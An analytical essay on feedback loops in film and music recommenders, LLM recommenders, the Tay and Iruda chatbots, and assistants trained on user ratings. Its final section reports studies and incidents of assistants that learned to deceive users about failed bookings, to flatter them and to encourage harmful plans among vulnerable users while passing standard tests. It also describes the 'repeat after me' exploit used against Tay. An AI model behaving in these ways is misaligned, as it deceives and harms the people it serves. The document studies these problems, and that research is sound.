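In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender on the ratings and used it to give every user a list of films. Simulated users then picked films from their lists and were more likely to pick those near the top. A formula calculated a rating for each pick from the user's usual ratings, the film's average and random noise. The researchers added these ratings to the data and retrained the recommender. They ran this simulation with three recommenders, including one that offered each user the most popular films that user had not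 seen.

To measure drift, they compared the mix of genres in each user's record with the mix at the start. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up

*p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

over all genres, where *p* is the genre's share at the start and *q* its share now. A record that has not changed scores 0. One that goes from half comedies and half thrillers to three-quarters comedies scores 0.14.

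With all three recommenders, the recommended films became more popular on average and users' records drifted further from where they began. Men's and women's records also became more alike, mainly because women's moved towards the original average for all users, which men had dominated. Women's records drifted significantly more than men's in every case, though Mansoury and colleagues show the difference only in graphs, without giving numbers.

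The simulation probably exaggerates the drift. Its users choose films by their position on the list, whether or not the films suit them, and never search for films themselves. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that real users may skip poor suggestions or use the service less.

It is also unclear why women's records drifted more. They may have done so partly because they were shorter, averaging 144 ratings compared with 174 for men. If each user added one film per round, the 20 new films would make up 12% of the average woman's record and 10% of the average man's. Some of the extra drift could therefore affect anyone who rates few films. Mansoury and colleagues suggest grouping users by record length in future work, which would help test this.

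They also offer a mathematical argument that popularity must keep rising. If the data contain *N* ratings and users add *K* more for films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the average popularity of the data rises by

*K* × θ / (*N* + *K*).

With 1,000 existing ratings, 100 new ones and a popularity difference of 50, the average popularity rises by about 4.5. But this assumes that in every round the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data, which is most of what the argument is meant to prove.

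Other studies of listeners have used records from the music website Last.fm. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the recommenders tested intensified popularity bias for women, though it did not simulate a feedback loop. *Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and Walder, 2024) simulated a loop and found that most models reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country. In the long run, this affected listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, the most. It harms both listeners and artists, since Finnish listeners hear less local music and Finnish musicians lose part of their home audience.

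### Where the first woman appears

The two harms can also occur separately. A listener who gets only songs by men may be happy with them, while women who make similar music lose listeners. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) studied this problem in *Break the Loop* after interviewing nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular styles of music, but all agreed that services should promote women.

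The researchers trained a common type of recommender on Last.fm listening records. They included only solo artists listed as male or female, which left out bands and non-binary musicians. In the larger collection, with 112,291 listeners and 33,325 artists, women made up 25.3% of the artists people had listened to and 25.4% of those the system recommended, so by this measure the system reproduced the disparity almost exactly.

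The order of the lists was less equal. On average, the first man appeared at position 1.6 and the first woman at position 7.8. In a smaller collection, the averages were 1.7 and 9.3. These gaps matter because people pay most attention to the top of a list.

Part of this difference may arise because women were unevenly spread across lists. If women made up a quarter of every list in random order, the first woman would appear at about place 4. Her average place would be later if some lists contained mostly women and others almost none, even if the system never ranked a woman below a man the listener liked less. The first man also appeared slightly later than he would in a random order, which suggests that the lists were somewhat uneven.

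Recommending the same most popular artists to everyone moved women much higher up the list. In the larger collection, the first woman appeared at position 1.1 on average. However, these lists were much less accurate and included only 336 artists in total, compared with 15,194 for the normal system. Reducing the gender gap at the top of the list can therefore leave nearly all women artists worse off.

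### Moving men down the list

Ferraro and colleagues then simulated 20 rounds of listening and retraining, in which every user listened to all ten recommended artists. To help women, they moved each man down the list by a fixed number of places before showing it. A shift of seven places moves a man from place 1 to place 8, just behind a woman at place 7. This shift gave a good long-run balance between the positions of the first man and the first woman, which is unsurprising given the average gap in the original lists.

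Women's share of the recommendations changed much less. Moving men down seven places raised it to almost 2 percentage points above women's share of the original listening, and moving them down 20 places raised it to more than 6 points above. The recommendations also became less accurate, by an average of 4.9% with a shift of seven places and 15.0% with a shift of 20, on a standard measure that gives more credit for correct predictions near the top of the list.

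The feedback loop helped women in this simulation. As users listened to more women, the retrained model recommended more women even before re-ranking, so the re-ranking had to move fewer artists each time. A feedback loop that can preserve a disparity can therefore also reduce it once something changes the data. But the result depends on the assumption that users play everything they are offered. Real listeners might skip unfamiliar artists, and one of the musicians interviewed warned that a sudden change could make people leave.

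### Whether retraining widens the gap

The gap facing women artists does not seem to grow much in simulations, even without correction. Bauer and Ferraro (2023), in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, ran a similar loop for 20 rounds, and without correction women's share of the recommendations stayed about level. Alternating women and men raised their share to 50%, where it stayed. None of the remedies produced further improvement from one round to the next. Even the mildest, which only moved the first woman to the top of the list, reduced ranking accuracy by 13%.

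These simulations assumed that users listened to everything, so Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tried four kinds of user. Some chose at random, some tended to stop partway down the list, and some were also 10% more likely to play male artists. The kind of user made little difference to how fair the lists were to women, but re-ranking made a large difference. Fairness again changed little over time. But the simulations ran for only five rounds, and 10% is a mild preference, so stronger prejudice among listeners could still matter.

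Results from a real service are more favourable. Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, analysed a month of Spotify streams. Women and mixed-gender groups received 23.55% of recommended streams and 21.75% of streams users chose themselves. The recommendations were therefore slightly more balanced than users' own choices, but they included playlists compiled by human editors as well as by algorithms.

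In a separate sample of 200,000 American subscribers, Epps-Darling and colleagues found that people whose recommended playlists included more women artists also tended to choose more women artists themselves. They measured recommended and self-chosen listening over the same 28 days, and Spotify's recommendations partly follow what people already play, so the correlation could arise partly or entirely because listeners' choices shaped their recommendations. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer nevertheless describe it as an effect of the recommendations.

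Simulation results can also depend on which comparison researchers make. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback loops in online shopping made each person's purchases more varied. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added music data, reached a different conclusion. People who followed recommendations more often seemed to end up with more varied choices than those who followed them less. But when the researchers kept how often people followed recommendations constant, variety fell over time with every recommender.

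Both findings can be true. Suppose two listeners each start with a variety score of 100. After a year, one who often follows recommendations has a score of 70, and one who rarely does has 60. Comparing their final scores suggests that recommendations increase variety, but both people's listening has narrowed. Neither analysis compares demographic groups, so the findings are more a warning about method than evidence of discrimination. Simulations also commonly simplify by giving every user the same way of choosing. Pera and co-authors argue, in work on films, that this ignores how differently people decide.

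Companies could settle some of these questions with live tests, and they already run some on feedback loops. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares several ways to weaken the loop on YouTube Music's homepage, but the aim is to show people more new and unfamiliar music rather than to treat any social group more fairly.

Industry is also involved in much of the research on remedies, with at least one industry author on 17 of the 24 studies that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed. The live tests in these studies mostly measured performance, such as how often people clicked. Only six or seven of the 24 studies measured both performance and fairness. The most popular fairness measure was the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a system spreads its recommendations across items. It can improve without helping women or any other particular group. The review covers only remedies, so it does not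 measure how common the harm is.

### Unusual tastes and protected groups

In *Algorithms are not neutral*, Stinson (2021) argues that the people who lose from collaborative filtering, those at the edges of a distribution, are "literally marginalized people, whom non-discrimination law is supposed to protect". If so, a recommender that serves unusual tastes badly would nearly always serve disadvantaged groups badly too.

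Discrimination laws generally protect people by characteristics such as sex, race, religion and disability, and often by age or national origin. Women who rate films, women who record songs and deaf viewers like Eve belong to protected groups, and Finnish listeners may too, where the law covers national origin. People who like both death metal and musicals, one of Stinson's examples of an unusual combination, do not. These laws also apply only to certain activities, such as hiring and housing, so they may not cover a poor film suggestion to someone in a protected group.

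Some evidence supports the link between unusual tastes and disadvantage. Women were a minority on MovieLens, and their records drifted more than men's. Stinson also describes Jewish users offered Christmas films, and a hair salon owner who struggled to get the salon to appear in searches on the review site Yelp for terms such as "Black" and "relaxer". These are individual complaints, and Stinson says only that a bias towards popular items may be to blame.

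Other evidence shows that the link does not always hold. Stinson cites a study in which recommendation quality differed by sex and age, but the larger group did not always get better recommendations. On Spotify, male and female listeners did not differ significantly in how much they played women artists, so being a woman did not make a listener unusual in that respect.

The claim is most plausible when belonging to a group directly affects what people want, for example through language, religion or disability. It is not true in general, because many people with rare tastes face no disadvantage outside the recommender. Researchers could test it by measuring whether members of disadvantaged groups have tastes further from the average than other people do, but none of the studies described here did so.

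The distinction also affects the remedy. A service could help everyone with unusual tastes without knowing who belongs to which group, for example by sometimes offering less popular films or songs. But women artists might gain little if most of the newly recommended artists were men.

### Language models as recommenders

A large language model can rank items by reading them, without records of what similar users liked. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this avoids the problems of collaborative filtering, using posts from the social network X rather than films or music. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 people who had stated their sex, age, race and six other characteristics in a survey, so the researchers did not have to guess these from the text.

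Three models, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeatedly chose 10 posts out of 100. The researchers varied the instructions, for example by asking for the most popular posts or the ones most likely to start a debate. They also varied whether the models saw only the text, or also likes, follower counts and the author's characteristics. This gave 90 combinations, each tested on the same 100 sets of posts.

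Even when given only the text of the posts, the models favoured some groups. The share of authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest, while the share aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share of Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. When the models were told to choose posts that would provoke debate, the share of men was 11.5 points higher, but there was almost no difference between the sexes when they were told to choose popular posts.

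Part of the explanation is that the models favoured longer and more negative posts and, with neutral instructions, posts about news and social issues. The share of posts on these topics was then 27.6 percentage points higher among those the models chose. Such posts made up 48.7% of what the oldest authors wrote but only 15.3% of what the youngest wrote, so a model that favours them will also favour older people, even without information about anyone's age.

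The preferences that Pagan and colleagues measured explain only part of the differences in selection. After they accounted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the typical statistical link between a group and its chance of selection shrank by about a third, and 25 of the 78 significant links were no longer significant. The lower selection of Black authors remained significant only for Claude. The remaining differences could reflect features of the writing that the researchers did not measure, or information about the author that the models inferred from the text.

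Adding likes, reposts and follower counts to the models' input generally widened the existing differences, although older authors lost some of their advantage. Also adding the authors' characteristics changed little. Hiding people's race or sex from a language model would therefore not make its choices neutral, just as leaving race out of the hospital score did not make that score neutral.

Likes are interaction data, so they could also create a feedback loop in which posts promoted by a model collect more likes and then rank higher. The experiment did not test this, because it involved no real audience, personal recommendations or retraining. The sample was older than X's users as a whole and included only 86 Black authors, so the exact figures may not apply to the whole network. When given only the text, Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured posts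 by women.

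## Tay and Iruda, chatbots trained on conversations

A chatbot can work much like a film recommender, by searching stored sentences for the one that best suits the person it is replying to. Two chatbots that worked at least partly this way became notorious for insulting groups of people. Microsoft's Tay posted praise of Hitler within hours of its launch in 2016, after users set out to provoke it. Iruda, from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, sent replies expressing disgust at lesbians, which it picked from other people's private messages. There is little evidence that Tay learned much from its users, although it is the usual example of an AI system that learned prejudice from them. The link between Iruda's replies and its training data is much clearer.

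### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay imitated a young American woman and offered jokes, horoscopes and comments on people's selfies. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) explains that Tay used the technology of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly in China. Both programs could store conversations, search them for similar situations and rank the possible replies. Tay's makers also used anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

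The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day's events from Twitter and 4chan, an anonymous message board where some members enjoy provoking strangers. The first 4chan thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours, members sent the bot provocations more or less at random. These produced some laughs, but the blogger found no lasting change in the bot. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever text people gave it after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

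Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had posted more than 93,000 tweets, or nearly 100 a minute, far too many for staff to check one by one. It had also gained more than 50,000 followers, according to TechRepublic. Some tweets expressed hatred of Jews or feminists, and one said that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, was not a real woman. Others targeted the game developer Zoë Quinn, who had already endured a long online harassment campaign. Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms" in a tweet that Fortune (2016) reproduced.

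A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test and soon had to remove it again. The company released a different chatbot, Zo, that December.

### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

A bot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything. According to Fortune, journalists at Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot that only retweeted fans' messages to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in 2015. If all of Tay's offensive tweets had come about this way, the incident would show careless design but not the effects of training on user data.

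The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. But some were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

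The Gervais tweet shows that Tay could produce something offensive without being asked to repeat it. Another report in the AI Incident Database treats the tweet as proof that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language, but the words could have come from the data Microsoft used before the launch. Exploring Possibility Space suggests that the program had simply joined related words in the wrong way. "It was made up" would also fit a question about almost any doubtful story, so Tay could have picked it without having stored anything about the Holocaust.

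The blogger first believed that Tay stored the text it repeated and reused it in later conversations, but withdrew this claim hours later after finding no evidence of reuse. Microsoft had deleted many of the tweets, so the blogger relied on screenshots and cached pages and could easily have missed some examples.

Microsoft has never published the records that would settle the matter, so outsiders do not know whether Tay could reuse one person's message in a reply to someone else on the same day, how it ranked its possible replies, or whether engineers had built the repeat function on purpose. A commenter under the blog post who claimed to have worked on Tay called it a search engine and "NOT AI". Nobody has confirmed the commenter's identity, but the claim fits Neff and Nagy's description of a program that searches stored conversations. With Microsoft's logs, researchers could check whether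 unprompted abuse became more common during the day and whether its wording matched what the trolls had sent.

Other bots have learned abuse from users. *Exploring Possibility Space* quotes a developer whose chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The logs showed that its insults about Asians came from one hostile user. The developer left the bot running, and after a few months of other conversations the racist remarks had become rarer but had not stopped.

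Dilution could explain both the speed of the change and the slow recovery. If a new bot has learned 1,000 sentences and one user wrote 200 of them, that user's share is 20%. After the bot learns 9,000 more sentences from other people, the share falls to 2%. A new bot is therefore easy to corrupt, and trolls who keep coming back can prevent the recovery.

### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft gave two different explanations for Tay's offensive responses. In a statement quoted in Snopes' *the saga of twitter bot tay* (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The first explanation suggests that Tay had learned to be offensive, but users could have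 abused its commenting skills even if it had learned nothing.

Peter Lee, a vice president in Microsoft's research division, apologized for the company in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not say what the attackers had exploited. Exploring Possibility Space suggests that the repeat function was a tool developers had left in by mistake, and that ordinary software testing should have caught it. The blogger had no access to the code and acknowledges that this is a guess.

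Microsoft had expected some trouble and gave Tay fixed, safe replies about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn, and about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police. But a list of sensitive topics offers little protection when users can dictate whole tweets. The trolls are to blame for what they wrote, but Microsoft is also to blame for letting them publish it through an account in its own name, especially after what had happened to Coca-Cola.

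### A hundred million private sentences

Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The company also ran two apps, Textat and Science of Love, which analysed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. It used those conversations to build Iruda, so the chatbot could learn discriminatory language without trolls teaching it.

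Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes two uses of the data. Scatter Lab first trained Iruda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, or nearly 16,000 per user. It then filled a database with about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and the model answered each message with one of these sentences.

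Press reports in January 2021 quoted some of Iruda's replies. When asked about lesbians, it replied that it really hated them and found them disgusting. When asked what it would do if it were disabled, it replied that it would have no choice but to die. It also disparaged Black people. These examples came from screenshots that users chose to share, so they show that Iruda produced such replies but not how often.

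Some users also abused the bot. Members of a Korean online forum called it a sex slave and shared ways to get around its block on sexual words. The bot has no feelings to hurt, as far as anyone knows, but it replied with stored sentences that real young women had written to partners and friends, with no idea that strangers would use them this way. These chats could also have skewed a later version if Scatter Lab had trained it on them without filtering out the abuse.

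Scatter Lab suspended Iruda less than three weeks after its launch, by which time about 750,000 people had used it. The company apologised for the discriminatory replies and said they did not reflect its views. By then, customers of its other apps were also protesting about the use of their messages, and some had noticed what looked like real names and addresses in Iruda's replies.

### From one chat to 750,000 users

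Since the replies came from a fixed database, somebody must have typed each sentence before Iruda used it. But Iruda may have done more than copy young women's prejudices, because a sentence could have meant something else in the original chat. A woman who wrote "I really hate them, they're disgusting" could have been talking about cockroaches. If the model then selected her sentence as the reply to a question about lesbians, it would have created an insult that was nowhere in the data.

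Even if the insults were genuine, the way Iruda selected replies could have made them more common in its replies than in the stored conversations, as with Taori and Hashimoto's image model that labelled every picture "nurse". Suppose 30% of the stored sentences that would fit a question about lesbians are hostile. A bot that always picked the highest-scoring sentence would give everyone who asked that question the same answer, so either none or all of its answers would be hostile.

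Nobody has published the share of hostile sentences in Iruda's database or in its replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it expressed prejudice more often than the people whose messages it reused. But it did spread their prejudice to a much larger audience. A remark that one woman made to one friend became a possible reply to 750,000 people. If one user in 1,000 asked a question that triggered it, 750 people would have seen it.

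Tay also gave users' insults a bigger audience by repeating them, but only when someone asked it to. Its unprompted tweets cannot be compared with the data. Neither case shows abuse growing over successive retrainings. Tay was online for less than a day, and Iruda's database came from conversations on other apps, so the insults people saw in January 2021 did not depend on what earlier users had typed to Iruda.

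### The second Iruda

Scatter Lab brought Iruda back in 2022. The new version used a language model to write replies instead of picking them from customers' messages, as the original had. The company said it had removed personal details from the training conversations and added software to detect sexual, insulting and discriminatory language. Users who kept sending abuse got warnings and could lose access.

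Generating new sentences protects the women whose words the old version had reused, but it does not by itself remove prejudice. A model trained on conversations hostile to lesbians can still generate new sentences that are hostile to them. Protecting targeted groups therefore depends mainly on the detection software, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as other toxicity filters. If the company trains on new chats, blocking abusive users also keeps some of the worst material out of the data.

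### The penalty and the lawsuit

On 28 April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, announced that it had found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, or about 172 won (some 15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. Jo calls this the first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

The main dispute was about consent. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the possible uses of customers' data, and customers accepted the policies by logging in. The regulator decided that this was not enough, since nobody reading those words could have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, used information about people's sex lives without asking separately, and kept data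 from people who had closed their accounts. It had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training.

Jo reports that even experts disagreed about the case. A strict rule seems right here, even though it makes it harder for a small company to build a chatbot that talks naturally, because natural conversation is mostly private. The other person in a chat may never have opened either app. People also write things to close friends that they would not say in public, so private messages may give a model more prejudice to learn from as well as more natural speech.

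Users began a lawsuit against Scatter Lab in January 2021, with about 300 people expected to join at first, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour on 12 June 2025. Scatter Lab had argued that it had disguised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which would not have required consent. The court rejected both arguments, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* explains.

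*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per affected user and that Scatter Lab appealed. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been published. The cost of ignoring consent depends heavily on how many people sue. If 300 people each received the maximum, the total would be 120 million won, not much more than the penalty, but if all 600,000 users received the minimum, it would be 60 billion won.

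### What the insulted groups could claim

The penalty and the judgment compensate or protect people whose messages Scatter Lab used, but offer no remedy to lesbians or disabled people for being targets of Iruda's replies. In 2021 South Korea had no general law against discrimination, although legislators had proposed one several times.

Disabled people did have their own law, which covers humiliating language as well as unequal treatment. In a November 2025 case under this law, reported in the Supreme Court Library of Korea's *Korean Lower Court Reports* (2026), a disabled worker had lost a place on a government job scheme because of a rule about people who need long-term care. The Seoul Central District Court ordered the state to pay damages and delete the rule, and the case then went to appeal. A disabled person who read Iruda's reply in a screenshot would have had a harder time proving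 personal harm than this worker, who had lost a job under a written rule.

Defamation law offers little help to either group. One requirement for a claim is that the statement identify its victim clearly enough, which the Supreme Court considered again in a February 2026 ruling listed in the Supreme Court Library of Korea's *Korean Supreme Court Reports* (2026). A remark about lesbians in general identifies no one. A lesbian user who received it would also have to explain who made it, since the woman who typed the words had not sent them to her and Scatter Lab had not written them.

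Scatter Lab received a penalty over Iruda under privacy law only because it had been careless about consent. If every customer had knowingly agreed to the use of their messages, the company could have built the same bot, with the same replies about lesbians, without breaking the rules that led to the penalty.

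## Chatbot assistants trained on users' ratings

Unlike Iruda, which picked its replies from stored sentences, assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write new ones, and their makers train them partly on people's ratings of earlier answers. This training can favor answers that please vulnerable people but harm them, and pooling the ratings can make an assistant follow the majority's taste. Researchers have produced the first problem with simulated users, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that ratings had apparently helped to make too agreeable. Language models also produce harsher judgments of African American English (AAE) than of standard English, and some have given weaker answers to people described as having little schooling. There is much less evidence that users' ratings caused these gaps.

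### From a rating to a new model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing (pretraining). Engineers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The next stage uses ratings from people, who either pick between two answers to the same question or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

People can rate only a tiny fraction of what an assistant might write, so engineers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. It reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

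exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The score is a proxy label, like the cost of care in the hospital case. It predicts whether people will approve of an answer, but they may approve of answers that are false or bad for them.

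Companies have traditionally paid people to rate answers, but customers' ratings are free and arrive constantly. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask users for feedback on AI features. It reports that major providers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, say publicly that they use such feedback to help improve and monitor their systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes human feedback as still central to training assistants, although companies now also use artificial examples based on written principles. Neither paper reports how much of this feedback comes from customers or how much weight it has in training, so outsiders cannot tell how strong a feedback loop any particular assistant has.

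### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, revised 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what an assistant learns when trained only on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated ones, and the new version talked with the simulated users in the next round.

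The conversations covered 28 narrower situations, which the researchers call sub-environments, in four settings:

- In therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting them.
- In booking, the assistant's booking tool failed, but users could not see this and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice, users were unsure about trying something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it.
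- In politics, users revealed an opinion and rewarded agreement.

At first, all the users gave this kind of rating. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views. In the advice setting, it left out the dangers of what users were considering, and more users went ahead.

In real therapy-like conversations, many people would value honest advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of vulnerable and other users. A language model wrote a short background for each user, and the vulnerable users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

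A small example shows why training rewards this. Suppose honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 30% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the results are:

| What the assistant does | Thumbs-up from all users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 31.2% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

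The assistant gets the most approval by harming the 2%. In the earlier voice-assistant example, people who stuttered were disadvantaged because the system had to use the same wait time for everybody. A language model can respond differently to each kind of user, so it can closely fit what even a very small group approves of, which may differ from what is in that group's interests.

Average results can hide this harm. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the truth). Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

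Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Second, they used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in several settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and unexpectedly learned to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

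No real person rated these answers, so the study cannot show how many people would reward harmful advice. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They also trained on users' ratings alone, whereas companies combine ratings with other signals. However, the model targeted gullible users even without being told that they were gullible, and harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. If even a few real users reward bad advice and reveal something about themselves in the conversation, training could produce the same result.

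Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit than users, because an assistant usually has no information about the individual rater. It can learn what pleases raters on average but not what works on one lonely or suggestible person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

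The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change, including the use of ratings, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably made the shift worse. This was the company's own early assessment. It did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs ratings, which would show how much difference they made.

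OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. User approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to produce answers users approve of, because sycophancy can raise both the training reward and the test result. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

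The episode shows that ratings from real users can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used assistant, but not that the model singled out vulnerable people the way the simulated assistant did. OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence but did not report which users received harmful answers or what happened to them.

### What real users reward

Sharma and colleagues later searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners, which people apparently sent unchanged and sometimes regretted.

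Severe risks of this kind were rare. The most common, a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

This supports a central assumption of the simulation, that some people approve of answers that may harm them. But it doesn't test what training on those ratings would do. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and conversations about relationships may attract more thumbs-up than requests for computer code, whatever the quality of the advice. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see what people did afterwards.

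They also tested a reward model given Anthropic-style training, which is meant to make it safer by teaching it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It too sometimes preferred the riskier answer, so a company that replaced customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with such a model would not necessarily solve the problem.

Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this, but so could a change in who left ratings or how much people trusted Claude. No published study seems to have retrained an assistant on real customers' ratings, then measured whether it treated vulnerable people worse.

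### How 80 people outvote 20

Ratings can also fail a group even when its members know what is good for them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit all the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The usual way of combining ratings makes this problem worse.

Suppose 100 people with a recent diagnosis compare two answers. Answer A is a brisk list of practical steps, and answer B starts by asking how the person is coping. Eighty prefer A and 20 prefer B. At this stage, a reward model can reproduce the split exactly by scoring A about 1.39 higher than B, which the formula above converts to an 80% chance that A is preferred.

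The assistant, however, learns to get the highest score it can. With no other constraint, it would always write A, and the 20 would never get the answer they prefer. Engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. If it began by writing A and B equally often, and β is the strength of the penalty, then after ideal training the ratio of A to B is

4^(1/β) to 1.

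When β is 1, the assistant writes A 80% of the time, matching the vote. At 0.5, it writes A 94% of the time, and at 0.2, it writes B only about once in a thousand answers. A reward model can therefore represent the minority's preferences accurately and still produce an assistant that almost never writes the answer the minority prefers.

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) examines how preferences differed in 1,300 emotional-support conversations. It counts a conversation as part of the majority if the person seeking help gave more than 60% of the replies a high rating, which put 81.4% in the majority and 18.6% in the minority.

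In the majority, replies that dealt with feelings got a high rating 94% of the time, and more practical replies, such as questions and suggestions, got one 91% of the time. In the minority, which was less satisfied overall, the figures were 44% and 33%. Both groups preferred replies that dealt with feelings, but the choice mattered much more to the minority, where the gap was 11 percentage points rather than 3. A pooled vote would have picked the right style here, but it would have understated how much the choice mattered to the minority.

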